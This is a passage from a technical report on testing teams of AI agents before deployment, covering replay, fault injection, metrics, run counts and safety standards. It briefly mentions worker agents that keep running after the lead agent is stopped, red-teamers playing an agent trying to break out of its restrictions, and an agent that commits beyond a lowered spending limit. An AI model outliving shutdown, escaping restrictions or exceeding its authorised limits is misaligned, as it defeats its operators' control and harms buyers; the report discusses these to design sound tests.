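Replaying logged operations makes the workload more realistic, but the tester can replay only events that the team doesn't influence, such as customers' orders and machine breakdowns. A traffic jam in the log resulted from the old controller's decisions, and the new team might have avoided it or caused one elsewhere, so the simulator has to recalculate traffic from the new team's choices. In a supply chain, a tester can replay what shoppers bought, but not what the wholesaler ordered, because the wholesaler's orders depend on the retailer's.

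Shadow running, in which the team receives live data but has no control, tests the team under conditions that are hard to simulate, such as late or missing sensor readings. Unlike DESBench, it also doesn't pause the clock while the agents decide. But the old system's actions determine what happens next. If the new team would have sent a robot through aisle 6 but the old system sends it through aisle 5, the team's next decision starts from aisle 5. The operator can therefore judge each decision separately but can't see what a series of them would have led to. Agreement with the old system is also a poor measure of quality, since the new team is supposed to be better.

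In a limited release, the team might control one block of aisles during one shift. The old planner must be ready to take over from wherever the new team has left the robots, and the operator should practise the switch. With language-model agents, stopping the lead agent may not be enough, because the workers it started can keep running. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown order pass down to every worker, and that each worker have a time limit in case the order doesn't reach it. Payments and signed orders are harder to undo, so a first release should leave them to people or hold them for a waiting period.

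However, a successful pilot can give false reassurance, because pilots usually have more human supervision than full deployments. According to the 2025 report, this can hide coordination problems until the supervisors leave. An operator could reduce supervision in steps and check after each step whether the results have worsened.

### Breaking things on purpose

According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), chaos engineering, a form of fault injection, grew out of tools at Netflix that caused failures in running systems to check whether the service survived. *MA-Mesh* (2026) injects faults into teams of agents by abruptly stopping an agent, corrupting its instructions, or corrupting the messages between agents, both separately and in combination.

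Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, carried out a large test of faulty messages between language-model agents, with more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. Each run followed these steps:

1. The researchers chose a type of fault, such as a lost, late or incomplete message, and the point at which to inject it. They used three points: requests for an action, observations that came back, and evidence that one agent passed to another for checking or a decision.
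2. A program intercepted the message after the sender had written it and before the receiver read it. In runs without a fault, messages went through the same program unchanged, so the extra software couldn't explain a difference.
3. The researchers checked whether the fault had reached the receiver. If the run had ended too early for that, they didn't count it as a test of the fault.
4. They followed the effects through the team's later work and recorded whether the task succeeded.

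Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2 percent ended in a failed task. Each of these runs contained a deliberate fault, so this figure doesn't estimate how often such teams fail in normal use.

Flat teams succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs with faults, compared with 3.3 percent for agents working in sequence and 3.2 percent for a hierarchy. Almost all of this advantage came from runs where the fault hit evidence passed on near the end. In flat teams, the agent that needed the evidence could often still get it by another route. When faults hit requests or observations, the three structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. Switching to a flat structure rescued 19 to 27 percent of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued less than 5 percent. These figures support giving important evidence a second route, but not making every team flat.

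Where the records were complete enough to tell, 20.7 percent of failures gave no immediate sign that something was wrong. For messages that arrived with part of their content missing, the share was 76.2 percent. A message such as "pump 4 checked, pressure normal" looks complete even if the software has cut off "but temperature rising". Counting error messages would miss these cases, so the tester has to check the final result against a known answer.

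A small delay can also lead to a much longer one. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) measured how much longer teams ran when a message was delayed by one second. In a simple team with a planner and a programmer, delaying the message between them made runs an average of 1.3 seconds longer. In ChatDev, the simulated software company, runs took an average of 59 seconds longer but a median of only 6.6, so a few very slow runs greatly raised the average. Some of that extra time may be unrelated to the delay, since the messages in a team of language models usually vary between runs. Repeated runs without a delay would show how much the running time normally varies.

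*MA-Mesh* chooses faults independently for each agent, so it will almost never stop a whole team at once, as a power cut can. To test how the team copes with a shared failure, an operator has to inject one, for example by cutting off the language model that all the agents use.

The people who supervise the agents need testing too. The Gradient Institute's 2026 report suggests inserting known errors into the decisions that staff have to approve, and measuring how many they catch under a normal workload. An operator that relies on staff to stop unsafe actions should know what share of errors they catch.

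### What to measure

A pass mark needs several measures, because a team can improve on one by getting worse on another. In DESBench, the factory with the least lateness also left almost half of its jobs unfinished. The operator should set the limits before the tests, so nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

- *Result against a single-agent baseline.* A team that completes 70 percent of its tasks is doing well if one agent with all the information completes 50 percent, and badly if that agent completes 90 percent. Both should attempt the same tasks, with the same budget.
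- *Rule violations.* These include entering a closed zone, exceeding an energy limit or overriding another user. The tester should list serious violations separately, since an average can hide one dangerous action among thousands of harmless ones.
- *Delay.* This is the time from an event, such as a new order, until the team has dealt with it.
- *Messages and cost.* These cover the messages sent, the computing used and the time people spend helping. A team may match a single agent's result at five times the cost.
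- *Recovery time.* This runs from the end of a fault until the team is back to normal, for instance within 5 percent of its usual output. The work lost in the meantime belongs in the record too.
- *Worst runs.* These are the highest cost, the longest delay and the average of the worst 5 percent of runs.

Comparing the average cost of each team's worst runs can reverse a decision. Suppose team A costs 100 in every one of 100 runs, while team B costs 80 in 99 runs and 1,500 in the other. Team B has the lower overall average, at 94.2, but its worst five runs average 364, compared with 100 for team A. An operator that can't afford a bill of 1,500 should choose team A.

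Language models often count the violations when the evidence consists of long conversations. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the model's judgements against those of people, and repeating the check after any meaningful change to the team. Otherwise, violations may appear to drop only because the model has started to miss them.

### How many runs are enough

A team that passes every test can still have a failure rate well above zero. Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5 percent:

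$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. At that rate, a team that does the task 2,000 times a day would fail about 20 times a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one of $n$ runs fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about $4.7/n$.

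That many runs are practical in a robot simulation but can be impractical with language models. Repeating the 74 office scenarios by Paliskara and colleagues 300 times with an Opus 5 team would take about a trillion tokens. And if the tester finds a failure and changes an agent to fix it, the earlier clean runs no longer count, because they were done with the old team.

Runs that share a cause provide less evidence than their number suggests. Suppose a tester replays 10 days of warehouse records 30 times each, with different random choices by the agents. If failures depend entirely on the day, the tester has only 10 independent tests, and the failure rate could be as high as 26 percent. A common approximation for cases in between is

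$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of runs that share a cause and $\rho$ is the correlation between them, from 0 to 1. With $m = 30$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the 300 runs are worth about 44 independent ones, and the limit is 6.8 percent instead of 1. A clean record gives no way to estimate $\rho$, because it contains no failures to compare. Testing 300 different days once each would avoid much of the problem.

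Results from a simulation also need a margin for the simulation's errors. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger the less the simulation resembles the real environment. If the team never failed in simulation, the product is zero whatever the factor, so it makes more sense to multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. With 300 clean runs and a factor of 5, the operator would plan for a failure rate of up to 5 percent. This figure is a planning aid with no exact level of confidence, because the choice of factor is a judgement.

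Reid and colleagues add that repeating normal conditions many times is a poor way to find rare failures. Injecting faults and looking for difficult situations finds them sooner. But failures in these runs don't show how often the problem would occur in practice, so the tester should report them separately from runs under normal conditions.

The number of possible teams grows even faster than the number of runs. If ten versions of an agent can fill six interchangeable places, and several places can have the same version, the number of different teams is

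$$\binom{10+6-1}{6} = \binom{15}{6} = 5{,}005.$$

Testing each of the 5,005 possible teams 300 times would take 1.5 million runs. If the six places on a team are different jobs, there are a million possible teams.

A tester can cover every pair of versions without testing every possible team. If the ten versions are labelled A to J, the four teams ABCDEF, ABGHIJ, CDGHIJ and EFGHIJ include each of the 45 pairs of different versions at least once. These tests may still miss a failure that occurs only in a particular situation or only when three versions run together. An operator can also reduce the number of possible teams by limiting which versions may run together. Retiring five of the ten versions leaves 210 possible six-member teams, counting those in which several members run the same version.

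### Replacing one agent to find the source

When a team fails, the log may contain thousands of messages, and several agents could have caused the failure. A tester can replace one agent, rerun the same cases and check whether the failures disappear. The replacement should be something with known behaviour, such as a script that always gives the correct answer for that role.

Suppose a planner, a worker and a checker fail in 12 of 20 cases. The tester runs the 20 cases again in three ways:

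| Team in the rerun | Failures |
|---|---|
| No change | 11 of 20 |
| Checker replaced | 10 of 20 |
| Planner replaced | 3 of 20 |

The effect of replacing agent $i$ is the difference between two failure rates:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{no change}) - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{agent } i \text{ replaced}).$$

The difference for the planner is 55 − 15 = 40 percentage points, which is probably more than chance. The difference for the checker is 5 points, or one case in 20, which could easily be chance. The unchanged rerun matters most when a tester repeats only the runs that failed, as Paliskara and colleagues did with the group orders.

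Researchers use the same method on single steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reruns one of an agent's steps, continues the run from there and measures how the outcomes change. The method worked on artificial cases with a known cause, which is encouraging, but real logs are harder. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that rerunning a whole task takes a lot of resources and gives results that are hard to interpret, because later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change.

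A rerun also has to begin from the same situation as the original run. If an agent's decision depended on the time of day or on a temporary file that no longer exists, restoring the visible conversation isn't enough. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) is about which reconstructed situations are good enough for later analysis. For a factory, the tester would need to save the machine settings, the waiting jobs and the agents' memories along with the messages.

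Even when a result clearly identifies a repair, it may not identify the original cause. When two robots with opposite rules collide at the single-lane aisle, replacing either one with a robot from the other team solves the problem, so the fault lies in the combination rather than in either robot. *ReplayRCA* (2026) similarly notes that the step in a log where a change fixes a failure can be the failure's earliest cause, but doesn't have to be.

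When two agents are both at fault, replacing only one may change nothing. For example, if each has an outdated manual and either manual is enough to spoil the job, the team succeeds only after the tester replaces both agents. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) tested methods on 90 artificial cases with known sets of repairs. Changing one event at a time scored zero on a measure of how completely it found those sets. In a team of six agents, testing each replacement alone and every pair of replacements takes 21 sets of reruns, which is manageable.

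Harm may also have no decisive agent or step, arising instead from many actions that were each reasonable. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*. Operators can then attribute the harm only to the group. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which person is responsible for the system, so that accountability doesn't depend on tracing the harm to one agent or step.

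### A motor that restarts twice

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example of how several small defects can combine even though each part passes its own tests. In the example, a group of agents helps set up an industrial drive, the unit that controls an electric motor. Some of the mechanisms come from earlier research, but Mirto and colleagues invented this combination of defects and chose the limits for illustration.

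1. The drive reports that its current is sometimes too high, and the agents begin a diagnosis.
2. A tool returns stored settings from before a recent firmware update (a change to the drive's built-in software). The data are in the correct format but out of date. A check of the version would raise a warning.
3. The planning agent divides up the diagnosis. When the testers replay the same fault, it chooses a different order and recommends a change before anyone has checked the version of the data. This breaks a rule about the order of the steps.
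4. An agent recommends raising the current limit and restarting the motor. After the update, this is outside the safe range, so a safety check should block it.
5. Nobody consults the agent that monitors temperature, and a second restart order goes out through another channel. A program that looks for duplicate actions would notice.
6. The operator accepts the remaining suggestion. The log doesn't record which version of the data led to it, so an investigator couldn't later explain why the agents made it.

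If the safety check in step 4 works, the unsafe order never reaches the motor. Mirto and colleagues include the last two steps to show what would happen without the check.

In the seven-stage programme, testing each agent alone with current data would probably find none of these faults. Injecting an outdated settings file would expose the missing version check. Repeated runs would reveal the changing order of steps, and only a test with all the agents could produce the duplicate restart. Trying to reconstruct the decision afterwards would show that the log is incomplete, so that exercise belongs in the programme too.

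The example also shows how a percentage from a small sample can be misleading. By step 4, two of the last 25 recommendations were unsafe, a rate of 8 percent, while the plant's limit is 2 percent. One unsafe recommendation in 25 is 4 percent, so the team can meet the limit only if none are unsafe. If the recommendations were independent, the long-run rate could be from about 2 to 25 percent. Mirto and colleagues point out that recommendations within one session usually aren't independent, which makes this range too narrow. They advise blocking a dangerous action immediately and using the rate only to detect a trend.

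### Teams that span several organisations

The Gradient Institute's 2025 report assumes that one organisation controls all the agents. That organisation can copy the whole team into a sandbox, stop any agent and change its instructions. The 2026 report also covers agents from several organisations that have agreed on common rules, and agents that meet strangers on the open internet. It repeats the advice to test the system as a whole, and suggests starting with few agents and few permitted actions. But when the agents belong to different organisations, no single organisation can carry out the whole testing programme.

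Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent negotiates with agents from five suppliers. The manufacturer can't read the suppliers' instructions or put their agents in its own sandbox. Reid and colleagues propose that the participants agree to test their agents in a shared environment and exchange the results. If that is impossible, the manufacturer can build a range of plausible supplier agents to test against, though Reid and colleagues describe this as less valid.

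The report mentions copies of the manufacturer's own agent as one option. These are convenient, but testing with them is self-play, which can hide the clashes the test should find. Agents built by another team with a different model would imitate a supplier better, though still not reliably.

A shared test should include changes made mid-task. In an example from the 2026 report, a buyer authorises its agent to spend 20,000 dollars on servers, then corrects the limit to 10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. Within one company, the manager could perhaps cancel the order. Between companies, the seller may already have set the goods aside, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The test would lower the limit halfway through and check that the agent notices before it commits. A waiting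 period before orders become binding would let the buyer cancel if the agent missed the change.

On the open internet, operators don't even know which partners their agents will meet. The 2026 report advises them to assume that any partner may be hostile and to restrict what their own agents can do. Some testers then act as hostile partners, while others act as the agent's own model and try to break out of its restrictions.

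The reports therefore differ mainly on who can run a test and who can undo a mistake. Both offer guidance rather than experiments, so neither shows how many failures staged testing prevents. The 2026 report also describes standard methods for evaluating whole teams as an open problem, partly because the agents and the connections between them keep changing after the test.

### What safety rules require

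The main international standard for driverless trucks in warehouses and factories is ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks* (2023). It sets safety requirements for the trucks "and their systems" and the means of verifying them. The chapter on verification has headings for detecting people, stability, structural tests and dynamic tests, but none that names interaction between trucks. A test of interaction could come under a more general heading or among the detailed checks in an annex, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a compliant truck has passed one.

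This focus makes sense for a safety standard, because a truck that reliably stops for people protects them whatever the other trucks do, while two robots that wait at a free aisle are a nuisance but harm nobody. But interaction can also be a safety problem, since the fire at Erith followed a collision between robots.

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the cell or application around it, and the 2025 revision keeps this division. Whoever combines several robots in a cell has to assess the hazards of the whole arrangement. These can include robots getting in each other's way, but assessing such hazards is different from testing how learned controllers respond to each other.

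The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires an independent body to assess safety components, such as those that detect a person, if their behaviour evolves through machine learning. A learned route planner would normally fall outside this requirement if a conventional system handles the emergency stop. The Regulation also treats a group of machines as one machine if they are arranged and controlled to work as a whole, so the risk assessment includes their joint hazards. It sets the goals and leaves most of the methods to manufacturers and technical standards.

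None of the three seems to prescribe cross-play, injecting message faults, or repeating the team tests when one learned agent changes. Research offers little that regulators could adopt as is. In a survey of 262 papers on validating agents, Mirto and colleagues classed 47 as mainly about multi-agent systems. Most of the 47 used benchmarks, and none used an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which regulated industries use to show that a system is safe. These counts don't measure the quality of the research. For now, an operator that wants these tests will probably have to write them into the purchase contract, including who pays to repeat them after an update.
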